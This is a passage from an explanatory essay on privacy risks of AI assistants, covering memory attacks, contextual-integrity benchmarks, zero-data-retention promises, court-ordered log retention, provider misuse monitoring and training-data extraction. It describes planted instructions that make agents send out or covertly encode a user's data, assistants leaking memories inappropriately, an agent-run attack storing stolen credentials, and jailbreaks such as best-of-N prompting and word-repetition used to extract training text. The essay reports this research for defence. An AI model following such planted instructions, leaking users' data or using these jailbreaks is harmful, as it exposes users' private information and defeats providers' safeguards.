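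Das and colleagues note that security researchers have demonstrated memory attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini themselves, though vendors usually patched the flaws soon afterwards. In August 2026, Tencent's *Why AI Agent's Memory Becomes Attacker's Data Goldmine* described another technique, in which instructions hidden in web pages get an assistant to send out a user's data.

### When the assistant misjudges what to share

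A memory can also reach the wrong person without an attacker. The user told her assistant about the diagnosis so that it could get the tone of an email right. She might be glad if it later considered the diagnosis when planning a hike, but she would be horrified if it mentioned the diagnosis to her manager. The fact, its owner and the assistant's permission to read it are the same in all three cases, so a rule about who may search M_u can't block the disclosure to her manager without also blocking the other two uses.

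The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity is the standard account of the difference between appropriate and inappropriate sharing. It holds that privacy means information flowing according to the norms of the setting where somebody shared it. Whether a flow follows those norms depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms the sender passes it on. For example, a patient follows the norms of medicine when she tells her doctor about numbness in her hands, but the doctor would break them by telling the patient's employer, even if the information is true and she never called it a secret.

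CIMemories, a benchmark by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), tests whether models with memory respect such norms. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how it works. The model receives the memories of an invented user, then a task such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. For each combination of memory and task, a label states whether sharing is appropriate. Medical history, for example, does not belong in a loan application. Researchers then measure how often the model shares memories labeled inappropriate for the task.

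Small error rates add up over time. *It Takes Two* (2026) ran the benchmark on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and counted the share of facts that the model had leaked at least once. After 48 tasks it was about 26%. If a fact has the same chance p of leaking in each task, independently of the others, the chance that it has leaked at least once after n tasks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the chance of a disclosure is about 0.6% on each task, the chance of at least one reaches 26% after 48 tasks. A user who checked a few of her assistant's emails and found nothing wrong would therefore have learned very little about what it would disclose over a year.

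Training can help. The method proposed in *It Takes Two* kept the figure below 5%, compared with 21% for an earlier privacy-training method. But according to *Privacy Collapse*, further training for helpfulness can make a model disclose details unprompted, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A provider would therefore have to repeat the test after each update.

According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), many memories in CIMemories make sense only alongside others, and the public version lacks labels for much of the data, which makes results hard to reproduce. That study relied mainly on a different benchmark, PersistBench. Results from CIMemories are more useful for comparing a model before and after a change than for predicting how often a commercial assistant will share memories that embarrass its user.

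### Inferring a memory from ordinary answers

An assistant can reveal a memory without mentioning it. Suppose a user's assistant is arranging a hiking weekend for a group, and the outdoor company's booking agent asks about routes and accommodation. The assistant picks the shortest route and the lodge without stairs, then requests a rest day unprompted. Any one of these choices could be a matter of taste, but together they suggest that somebody in the group has trouble walking.

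Li and colleagues automated this kind of reasoning. Their attacker is someone the assistant is meant to deal with, such as a collaborator or a service provider. The attacker sends ordinary requests, never asks about memory, and sees only the replies and visible actions. The method looks for choices the assistant made that the request left open, and proposes a fact about the user that would explain them. It then picks further requests for which competing explanations predict different choices. It keeps an explanation only if later behaviour supports it and nothing contradicts it.

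They scored the results with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the attacker's claims that were right) and recall R (the share of the true facts the attacker found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Across four benchmarks and three memory systems, all with the open model Qwen3-14B, the attack scored 0.619 after at most 16 follow-up requests, while the best of seven older methods scored 0.100. Choosing the requests well mattered more than sending many. In a smaller comparison, a fixed list of about 15 follow-ups scored 0.281, and the adaptive method scored 0.651 with about the same number.

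Li and colleagues then tested the attack on memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, using 20 facts on each that they had confirmed were stored. Within three requests the attack averaged 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best older method, though on Google's service the difference was within the margin of error. Their example facts are preferences for travel photography, aquariums and bike rides. Preferences like these are stored to influence recommendations, so they should be the easiest facts to infer. An illness that seldom affects the assistant's choices would leave fewer clues, but the experiments don't show how many fewer.

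Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, looked for traces of memories subtler than explicit mentions. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 random subsets of 15 memories from one CIMemories profile and had it do the benchmark's tasks. They then trained a small model to guess from the output whether a particular memory had been in the context. It marked 63.8% of the present memories as present, along with 31.9% of the absent ones. A language model that looked only for explicit mentions marked 8.2% and 2.4%, respectively. Some correct guesses were easy because Claude had repeated the memory in its answer, but others concerned memories the answer never discussed.

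These error rates matter a great deal for a rare condition. If 1% of users have a memory recording some illness, and the trained model says yes, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a user really has it:

(0.01 × 0.638) / (0.01 × 0.638 + 0.99 × 0.319) ≈ 2%.

With a stricter threshold, the model found 14.0% of the memories that were present, with the same 2.4% false alarm rate as the simpler check. That would raise the chance to about 6%, which could help an attacker choose targets but is far too low to diagnose anyone. The experiment also covered only one invented person.

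Secret numbers leaked more. Fairoze and colleagues told eight commercial models to protect a random number, then gave them harmless tasks such as listing other numbers. Their trained decoders recovered every two-digit secret from the outputs of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of Claude's four-digit secrets. These are the best results over many combinations of task and decoder. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast showed no measurable leakage of secrets with four or more digits.

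The leak probably occurs because a model told to protect a number avoids writing it, which changes the numbers it writes instead. For a secret of N digits, Fairoze and colleagues measured this avoidance as 1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ, where P(secret) is how often the secret appears among the N-digit numbers the model produces. The measure equals 1 if the secret never appears and 0 if it appears as often as expected by chance. Models that avoided the secret more also tended to leak more. This explanation applies only if there is a specific protected value and the attacker knows its length, so it fits a stored PIN much better than a sentence about multiple sclerosis.

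### Protections that rely on the model's judgement

The simplest defence is to tell the model to keep memories private. In Gao and colleagues' test, this cut the malicious tool's recovery from 80.0% to 32.5%. Using a second language model to look for malicious instructions in the tool's replies cut it only to 54.0%. An attacker can keep rewording the instructions until some version gets past either defence. Firmer wording can also make the model leak more. When Fairoze and colleagues replaced a terse instruction to Claude Opus 4.6 with a long and emphatic policy, their decoder's per-digit accuracy rose from 5.4% to 64.3%, where guessing would give 10%.

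Checking the assistant's output has a similar weakness, because answers that are harmless individually can be revealing together. Li and colleagues tested two defences, one that checks whether a reply suits its setting and one that considers what the recipient could infer from it. After 16 follow-ups, their attack still recovered about 65% as much information against the first defence, and about 90% as much against the second, as it did with no defence.

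A more successful defence produces each answer twice, with and without personalization, and holds back choices that differ too much between the two. It reduced the average F1 to 0.187, but the assistant scored only 0.48 on a set of multiple-choice personalization tasks, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 under the other two defences. This loss is hard to avoid when the differences that reveal the user's preferences also make the answers useful.

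Filters that search the output for a known secret can miss it when it appears in another form. Fairoze and colleagues hid instructions that made two personal agents encode a nine-digit Social Security number in a feature of otherwise innocent text. They recovered the whole number from Claude Opus 4.6 in 52 of 70 trials and from Gemini 3.1 Pro in 29 of 70, though neither disclosed it when asked directly. A filter would probably have caught the number in Claude's output, because Claude also wrote it out openly in 69 trials, but Gemini never wrote it out openly.

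A product can also filter memories before they enter the context. Gao and colleagues tried a memory system that controls what the agent retrieves and summarizes it first. The malicious tool still recovered 55.0% of the records when the user called it often, and 69.5% in the test where the user called it once. (As noted earlier, summaries are meant to keep facts like an illness.)

### Protections that the software enforces

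Das and colleagues tested four rules that the software around the model applies regardless of what the model decides. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory that searches old conversations.

| Rule | Planted email succeeds | Average success on ordinary tasks | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | Nothing |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | Most recall of the assistant's earlier suggestions |
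| Save nothing after the assistant reads the inbox | 5% | 71% | Recall of anything from the rest of that session |
| Cut each record to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Detail in longer records |
| Block sending once untrusted text has entered the session | 0% | 71% | Reading email and replying in the same session |

The averages don't show how disruptive some of these rules would be. Few people would accept an email assistant that can't reply to the email it has just read, even if it does everything else well.

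The last rule comes with a proof. The software labels a session as tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory, and the label stays until the session ends. While a session is tainted, the assistant can't send anything, and any memory it writes is tainted too. An attacker can plant an instruction only through an email the assistant reads, so the resulting memory is tainted. The assistant can act on the instruction later only by retrieving that memory, which taints the new session and blocks sending. The proof holds for any model, however easily tricked, as long as the labels follow the information everywhere, but Das and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might copy tainted text into a memory without the label.

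Even with perfect labels, the rule tracks where text came from, not how private it is. The diagnosis came from the user herself, so the record of it is untainted and the assistant can still put it in an email to her manager. Preventing that requires limits on where sensitive memories can go. Gao and colleagues recommend classifying records by sensitivity and letting each tool receive only the kinds it needs, but they did not test this. A weather service doesn't need medical records, so the user would lose almost nothing if it couldn't receive them. For groups of agents, *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends fewer connections between agents and access controls on the ones that remain.

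Compartments apply the same idea to purposes, with one set of memories for work, say, and another for health. Their strength depends on whether the model can still read every compartment. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* studies a version that reorganizes the memories in the context without changing their content, so the model can still read them all and has to select which to use. If the software withholds the health compartment when the assistant writes to a colleague, the model can't use it by mistake. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes withholding memories in this way, based on the audience. The hiking plan is a hard case for any such boundary because the assistant needs the diagnosis to choose a route but must leave it out of the version that goes to the team.

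A chat without personalization avoids the problem by loading no memories, so neither stored information nor an instruction planted in an earlier session can influence an answer. The user's new messages are still exposed to the tools and web pages the assistant uses during that chat. She also has to explain her situation again each time, including her multiple sclerosis if she wants a suitable route.

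## What logs keep, and what zero data retention promises

Even if the user softens her email in a temporary chat, her words pass through the provider's servers, and the provider may log them. Companies make several promises about these logs that are easy to confuse.

### Four different promises

A provider that promises no training will not use a conversation to change a later model. One that promises no storage will not keep the conversation once it has answered. If a provider promises no human review, staff cannot read the conversation, though software may. A provider can also promise to delete conversations after a set time, but it stores them until then.

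A company can promise not to train on customers' data and still store it. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API (the interface developers use to build a model into their own software) unless the customer opts in. But by default it keeps logs of API prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Someone who broke into those logs could read a month of conversations, even if OpenAI had trained on none of them.

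Zero data retention (ZDR) is a promise not to store data, but companies usually combine it with other promises. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) tells eligible API customers that the company does not retain their prompts or answers after processing, that its staff cannot review them, and that it does not train on them without permission.

Most people can't get zero data retention (ZDR) for their own chats. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, ZDR does not apply to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans. Anthropic limits it to eligible APIs, products that use a business customer's API key, and its programming tool Claude Code on Enterprise plans. ZDR therefore covers a user's chats only in a product whose maker or owner has a ZDR agreement.

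### Where one request leaves copies

Suppose she uses an email assistant that a small company built on OpenAI's API. The table lists the places where OpenAI says data from her request may persist.

| Where a copy may persist | Ordinary API account | Account with ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt cache | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours |
| Abuse-monitoring log | Up to 30 days | Prompts and answers left out |
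| Answer stored for the developer's later use | At least 30 days by default | Not stored |
| Saved conversation, file or searchable document store | Until the developer deletes it | Until the developer deletes it |
| Outside tool | Depends on the tool's owner | Depends on the tool's owner |
| Image flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Kept for manual review | Kept for manual review |

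The promise not to train on data covers everything OpenAI itself holds here, but ZDR changes only two rows. It keeps her text out of the abuse-monitoring log, which OpenAI uses to enforce its rules. It also overrides the setting that stores answers, even if the developer's software turns that setting on.

Developers are most likely to overlook the fourth row. Some API features store data between requests, and OpenAI calls this data application state. If the email assistant saves whole conversations on OpenAI's servers, or builds its memory store with OpenAI's document search, that data stays there even though the account has ZDR. Anthropic has similar exceptions. Even under a ZDR agreement, it keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them, and it caches some data for up to 24 hours when a developer requires answers in a fixed format.

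OpenAI's promises don't cover outside tools. If the assistant sends the email to a translation service, that service's own policy governs how long it keeps the diagnosis and who can read it.

### What a shared cache can reveal

The prompt cache saves the server from processing the same text twice, so an answer starts sooner when a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. OpenAI encrypts the cached results and keeps them on the machine that runs the model. But an attacker may learn something without reading the cache, because a fast answer suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

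Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested commercial services for this problem in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They sent a prompt from one account so that the provider would cache it, then sent a prompt with the same beginning from another account and measured how long the answer took to start. They then used a statistical test to check whether these times and the times for prompts that nobody had sent before could plausibly come from the same distribution. They detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI, shared a cache across all their customers.

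The researchers told the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between customers or documenting how their caches work. Ending the sharing works well for strangers with separate accounts, but a developer often sends every user's requests through one account, so two people who use the same email assistant might still share a cache.

The server reuses results only while the two prompts match exactly from the start, so to test for "multiple sclerosis" in the user's email, an attacker would also have to reproduce everything she wrote before it. A medical form would be easier to attack if its wording is fixed and the diagnosis comes first, because the attacker could try one disease at a time. The experiment is strong evidence that caches leaked across accounts, but it didn't recover real users' secrets.

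### The court order that stopped deletion

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper and other news organisations wanted ChatGPT's logs, which might show users getting their articles through the chatbot, and worried that OpenAI was deleting this evidence.

On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* (2026) notes that the order covered even chats that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. OpenAI said ZDR customers were also unaffected because it had never stored their data. OpenAI objected to the order, but district judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

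That October, Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI could return to its normal deletion schedule, but it still had to keep the logs it had already set aside. A user who deleted her email chat in July 2025 would have seen it disappear from her screen while OpenAI kept a copy for the lawsuit.

In November 2025, Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that almost all of them were irrelevant to the case, but Stein upheld this order too, on 5 January 2026. The sample came from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. It therefore shows a different risk, that the other side's lawyers and experts could also obtain the conversations of people who never tried to delete anything.

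Filters that remove identifying details help, but they can miss a diagnosis and may leave in enough detail about the writer's job and deadline for a colleague to recognize them.

OpenAI no longer has to keep all newly deleted data, but a court could order it to do so again. Its API documentation still allows it to keep logs for more than 30 days when the law requires, and Anthropic makes the same exception. A promise to delete data therefore holds only as long as no court orders otherwise. A promise not to store data gave more protection in this case because there were no old logs to preserve. But the system's architecture doesn't guarantee that promise, because the text still passes through servers that the provider could configure to record it.

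### Why stronger models brought more retention

For years, providers could offer ZDR and still check for misuse by running an automated filter on each request. They now argue that filtering requests one at a time misses the most serious attacks. At a briefing reported by Axios, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access and security tools in another. Either conversation could come from an ordinary security researcher, but together they may suggest that a cyberattack is under way.

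Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden request until one gets past the safeguards. Small chances add up, as they do with leaked memories. If each variation independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 500 would succeed at least once about 92% of the time.

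A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests cannot detect that the same person has already tried 499 times. Real attacks can also last longer and involve more accounts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and other credentials between sessions.

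This is a good argument for comparing requests over time, but it doesn't show how long a provider needs to keep them or whether it needs the full text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports "substantial evidence of attempted misuse", but not how many attacks the company caught only because it had retained data. Without that number, outsiders can't weigh the benefit of a 30-day log against the risk of storing it.

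### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In March 2026, Anthropic finished an internal report on how changes to its retention policies could improve its safeguards. On 9 June it began requiring retention for Covered Models, its term for models whose capabilities it thinks warrant extra precautions. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which are generally available, and the matching versions of Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use.

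Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless it is investigating a safety problem or has a legal duty to keep them. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the stored conversations. If its automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they can't alter records each access. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* adds that Anthropic's general policy lets it keep flagged content for up to two years.

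The rule changed nothing for people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, since Anthropic already retained their chats. Businesses with ZDR agreements had to turn retention on if they wanted the new models, and many declined. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, did not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to expose its private questions. In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

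On 1 September Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and let some customers use Fable with ZDR until EFS was ready. According to Anthropic's current page, 30-day retention is still the default for every Covered Model. The temporary ZDR option covers the Fable models but not Mythos, and only for eligible customers' own internal business applications. Anthropic may change or withdraw it. Many readers saw this reported as a reversal. The headline of Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, gives that impression, but the article explains the arrangement more carefully.

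Under EFS, the customer stores prompts and answers in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that businesses could now use this kind of storage. According to Pogorelec, EFS is in public beta on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft to follow. When customers reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring instead of Anthropic.

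### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its own answer, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026, while Anthropic's customers were still complaining. Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its API documentation now refers customers to one.

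*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, draws on OpenAI's setup guide to describe the following process for a customer with ZDR.

1. An automated classifier flags an interaction, or the system picks it as part of a sample.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage.
3. The record stays there for 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete the record sooner.
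4. OpenAI keeps an index entry that tells its software where to find the record, but no copy of the text.
5. Automated systems look for patterns across related records. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives a category and a severity level, and the customer receives the full alert.

Convective dates the start of a phased rollout to 22 September. It sells advice on such agreements, but its description fits what OpenAI has published. OpenAI's staff don't see the text unless the customer chooses to share it, for example to appeal a decision. The exception is images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent cases, so it keeps flagged images for people to review, even for ZDR customers.

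ZDR also depends on OpenAI continuing to offer it. With prior written notice, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers. It may then keep their content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and exclude it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. It may instead keep flagged content and have people read it if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore differ less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic retains content by default but exempts some customers, while OpenAI can retain content even from customers it has approved for ZDR.

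### Comparing the designs

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing with ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | All prompts and answers | Prompts and answers for monitoring | Flagged and sampled prompts and answers |
| Who holds them | Anthropic, or the cloud company supplying the model | The customer | The customer |
| Who holds the keys | The provider; eligible customers can add their own | The customer | OpenAI, plus the customer if it adds its own key |
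| What happens after a flag | Approved reviewers can read the text | The customer gets a report without prompts or answers | OpenAI gets a category and severity; the customer gets the full alert |

Both newer designs make a theft from the provider less damaging, because the provider no longer holds a month of readable text. Both depend on the customer's settings. In September, Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a business that wants all three has to enable each one. In OpenAI's system, if a customer adds its own key, OpenAI cannot decrypt a stored record with OpenAI's key alone.

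"Our staff can't read it" is a narrower promise than "we can't read it", because the company's software still has to decrypt the text to scan it, as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out. The model also needs readable text to answer. Customer-held keys protect the stored record, but customers still have to trust the provider's promises about the live request.

A customer can check some of this. It can inspect its own storage, see which records are there, and log each time the monitoring software opens one. It can't see what the software does with the text afterwards, or confirm that no other copy exists on the provider's servers. Neither company had published an independent audit of its design when that comparison appeared in August. OpenAI's white paper gives outsiders a design to criticize, but a description can't prove that the running system matches it.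 (Sealed hardware that proves which software it is running could close part of this gap.)

A court can still order the customer to produce records in its own storage, and neither company has said whether someone suing the AI provider could obtain them.

If the user writes her email with an assistant that her employer provides, the customer is her employer. Under both newer designs, the conversation that mentions her multiple sclerosis may be stored for weeks in her employer's cloud account, where her employer decides who can read it. This protects the company's secrets from the AI provider but does much less to protect her diagnosis from her manager. She might have been safer with a log at Anthropic or OpenAI that nobody at her workplace could open.

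## What attacks recover from trained weights

A provider can delete a log after 30 days, but it has no comparable way to find and delete one sentence in a model's weights. If it trains a later model on the email chat, whatever that model learns about the user's diagnosis is copied to every server that runs the model and, if the provider publishes the weights, to anyone who downloads them. How much this could harm her depends on whether somebody can extract the diagnosis from the weights.

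Researchers have mostly tested these attacks on public text, such as web pages and books, because they can't tell whether an attack worked without knowing what the model trained on. The results apply only partly to private conversations. A private message appears in far fewer places than a famous book, but conversations usually enter training later than web pages, which can make them easier to recover.

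### How researchers measure extraction

The standard test takes 100 tokens of training text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it reproduces the next 50 (about 37 words) exactly. If they always take the model's most likely next token, the result is either yes or no.

Chat products choose words with some randomness, though, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Probabilistic extraction therefore measures how likely the exact continuation is. This chance, q, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

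q = p(t₁ | prefix) · p(t₂ | prefix, t₁) · … · p(t₅₀ | prefix, t₁, …, t₄₉).

Because q is a product of token probabilities, it shrinks quickly. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) point out that q would be only about 0.5% even if every token had a probability of 90%. They count a passage as extracted if q is at least 0.1%. Anyone who has the weights can calculate q without generating any text.

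An attacker who has access only to the product must sample the model repeatedly instead. If each sample contains the string with probability q, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, the same formula as for leaked memories. With q = 0.001, an attacker who takes 1,000 samples has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of seeing the string. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 samples.

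The standard test gives the attacker a large advantage by supplying the words that come just before the secret. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) calls text that a model reproduces under these conditions "discoverable", and reserves "extractable" for text that an attacker can obtain without access to the training data. The user's manager wouldn't normally have the first half of her message to the assistant, but he knows her name, her job and the deadline.

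### Telling memorization from a good guess

Suppose a model completes "My doctor diagnosed me with" with "multiple sclerosis". It may have memorized a user's message, but it could also have named a well-known disease that fits the sentence.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model predicts text correctly without having memorized it. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, and 5,000 from articles dated after its training data ended. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on, but also for about 1.84% of the new ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore be ordinary prediction. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long match is much better evidence of memorization.

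They turned the comparison into a statistical test. Given N passages that the model never trained on, the p-value for a suspected passage is

(1 + the number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

A small value means almost no comparable unseen passage is as easy for the model to produce. The test's reliability depends on how good this comparison is. Newer articles mention newer people and events, which a model may predict less well even if it has memorized nothing, so the true rate of lucky guesses could be somewhat higher.

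For personal details, researchers can check each answer against the training data. This check matters because a model asked for an email address will almost always write something that looks like one, whether or not it exists. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested the open model GPT-J-6B using only an email header with the sender, recipient and subject left blank. Over 5,000 prompts, the replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in the model's training data.

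### From GPT-2 to whole books

The first large demonstration was *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), in which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked OpenAI's GPT-2. They prompted the model with short strings from the internet and searched Google for its outputs. They confirmed about 600 memorized sequences, some containing names, phone numbers and email addresses. These made up roughly 0.00001% of the training data, but checking by hand was slow, so the true amount could have been far larger.

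Nasr and colleagues automated the checking. They had nine open models generate a billion tokens each and found between several hundred thousand and several million different memorized strings per model. ChatGPT at first seemed about 50 times more private than any earlier model, because it had been trained as a chat assistant to answer questions rather than continue text. But when they asked it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it eventually began to output other text, including training data. They recovered more than 10,000 training examples this way for $200.

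The researchers told OpenAI about the attack in August 2023 and waited 90 days to publish. ChatGPT later began to flag requests to repeat a word forever as possible violations of its terms. That stopped people from using this prompt, but it didn't remove anything from the weights.

More recent work has recovered much longer texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books by sliding a 100-token window through each book. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from the book collection used in its training, but nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. It could reproduce *Harry Potter* almost perfectly from a few opening words. Every model had memorized less than 0.4% of the novel *Sandman Slim*. A low average is therefore weak evidence about any particular text. The same method found only copyright notices and popular quotations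 in books published after the models' training, which is good evidence that it was detecting memorization.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues then attacked four commercial models in August and September 2025, in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and kept asking for more. If a model refused, they used best-of-N jailbreaking, which scrambled the letters and word order of the instruction. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly.

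| Model | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered | Variations tried before the model complied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

These are single runs with different settings, so they can't be used to rank the companies fairly. Most of the other books yielded 10% or less. When the 90-day disclosure period ended in December 2025, the attack still worked on some of the systems. By then, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product.

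All four models are old, but newer ones still memorize training data. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew a widely used coding test this year after finding that frontier models reproduced its reference solutions almost word for word.

Some claims about recovering books from models are overstated. One paper reported recovering up to 90% of some books after fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues convincingly that this figure doesn't measure memorization. The fine-tuning paper generated 100 outputs for every excerpt, counted any run of five matching words, and used prompts that contained detailed summaries of the target text. It did find some real passages hundreds of words long.

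### How repetition, size and timing change the risk

The most important difference between the user's message and *Harry Potter* is that she typed the sentence about her diagnosis once, while copies of the book and quotations from it appear all over the internet.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports how often two open models continued a training passage exactly. The rates were 0.9% and 0.8% for passages that occurred once in the training data, and 48.5% and 45.0% for passages that occurred at least ten times. The second group had only 26 passages, so its rates are rough, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

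If the 0.9% rate held for a million private messages, one attempt on each would recover about 9,000. But the attacker would need the preceding 50 tokens of every message, and some of the passages in the experiment may have been easy to predict without memorization.

Passages that occur often on the web differ from rare ones in other ways too, so a comparison like this can't isolate the effect of repetition. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Hubble* by randomly choosing how often each test passage appeared in the training data. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The inserted texts were book passages, invented biographies and chats, and each appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Apart from chance, any difference between these groups must come from the number of copies.

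When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens could supply a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy if the attacker already knew most of the rest. An attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse. This matters for the user because a colleague knows far more about her than a stranger does.

The other main findings were:

- The 8-billion-parameter model memorized text after fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter model. (An earlier experiment described in *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) found that a model ten times larger memorized about 19 percentage points more.)
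- With the same number of copies, memorization was weaker in the models trained on 500 billion tokens, because the inserted texts made up a smaller share of the data.
- When the copies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than if they had been spread throughout.

Commercial models are larger than Hubble's, which raises the risk, but they also train on far more text, which lowers it. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as in Hubble's larger training set. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger at that scale.

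### What this means for a fact typed once

A stranger is very unlikely to recover a user's message that appears only once, early in the training of a model on trillions of tokens. For ordinary users, this is probably the most reassuring finding in memorization research, and it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise.

But a person can mention a fact many times without repeating a sentence. A user might ask about fatigue in May, a new medicine in July and her health insurance in September, and mention multiple sclerosis in each chat. Wei and colleagues trained another set of models on differently worded versions of each biography, and attackers could still recover the personal details. When each biography appeared many times, an attacker who had only a name recovered more from the larger model if the copies were reworded than if they were identical. Removing exact duplicates from the training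 data would not prevent this kind of leak.

The inserted chats are the closest test of private conversations, although they too were invented. Each had a username and reflected a persona, such as someone with certain hobbies. The models barely beat chance at picking the right persona out of ten from a username. The best attack did better in the other direction, picking the right username from the persona 34% of the time after 64 copies of the chat, compared with 10% for guessing. So a model can link a person to things they implied in conversation, but in this experiment the chats had to be repeated many times.

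Rare details are also harder to protect than average results suggest. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on student essays, job applications and clinical cases. Stopping training when performance on new text stops improving, a common precaution, removed much of the memorization but helped least with rare, unpredictable details inside otherwise ordinary text. The diagnosis in an email about a deadline is this kind of detail.

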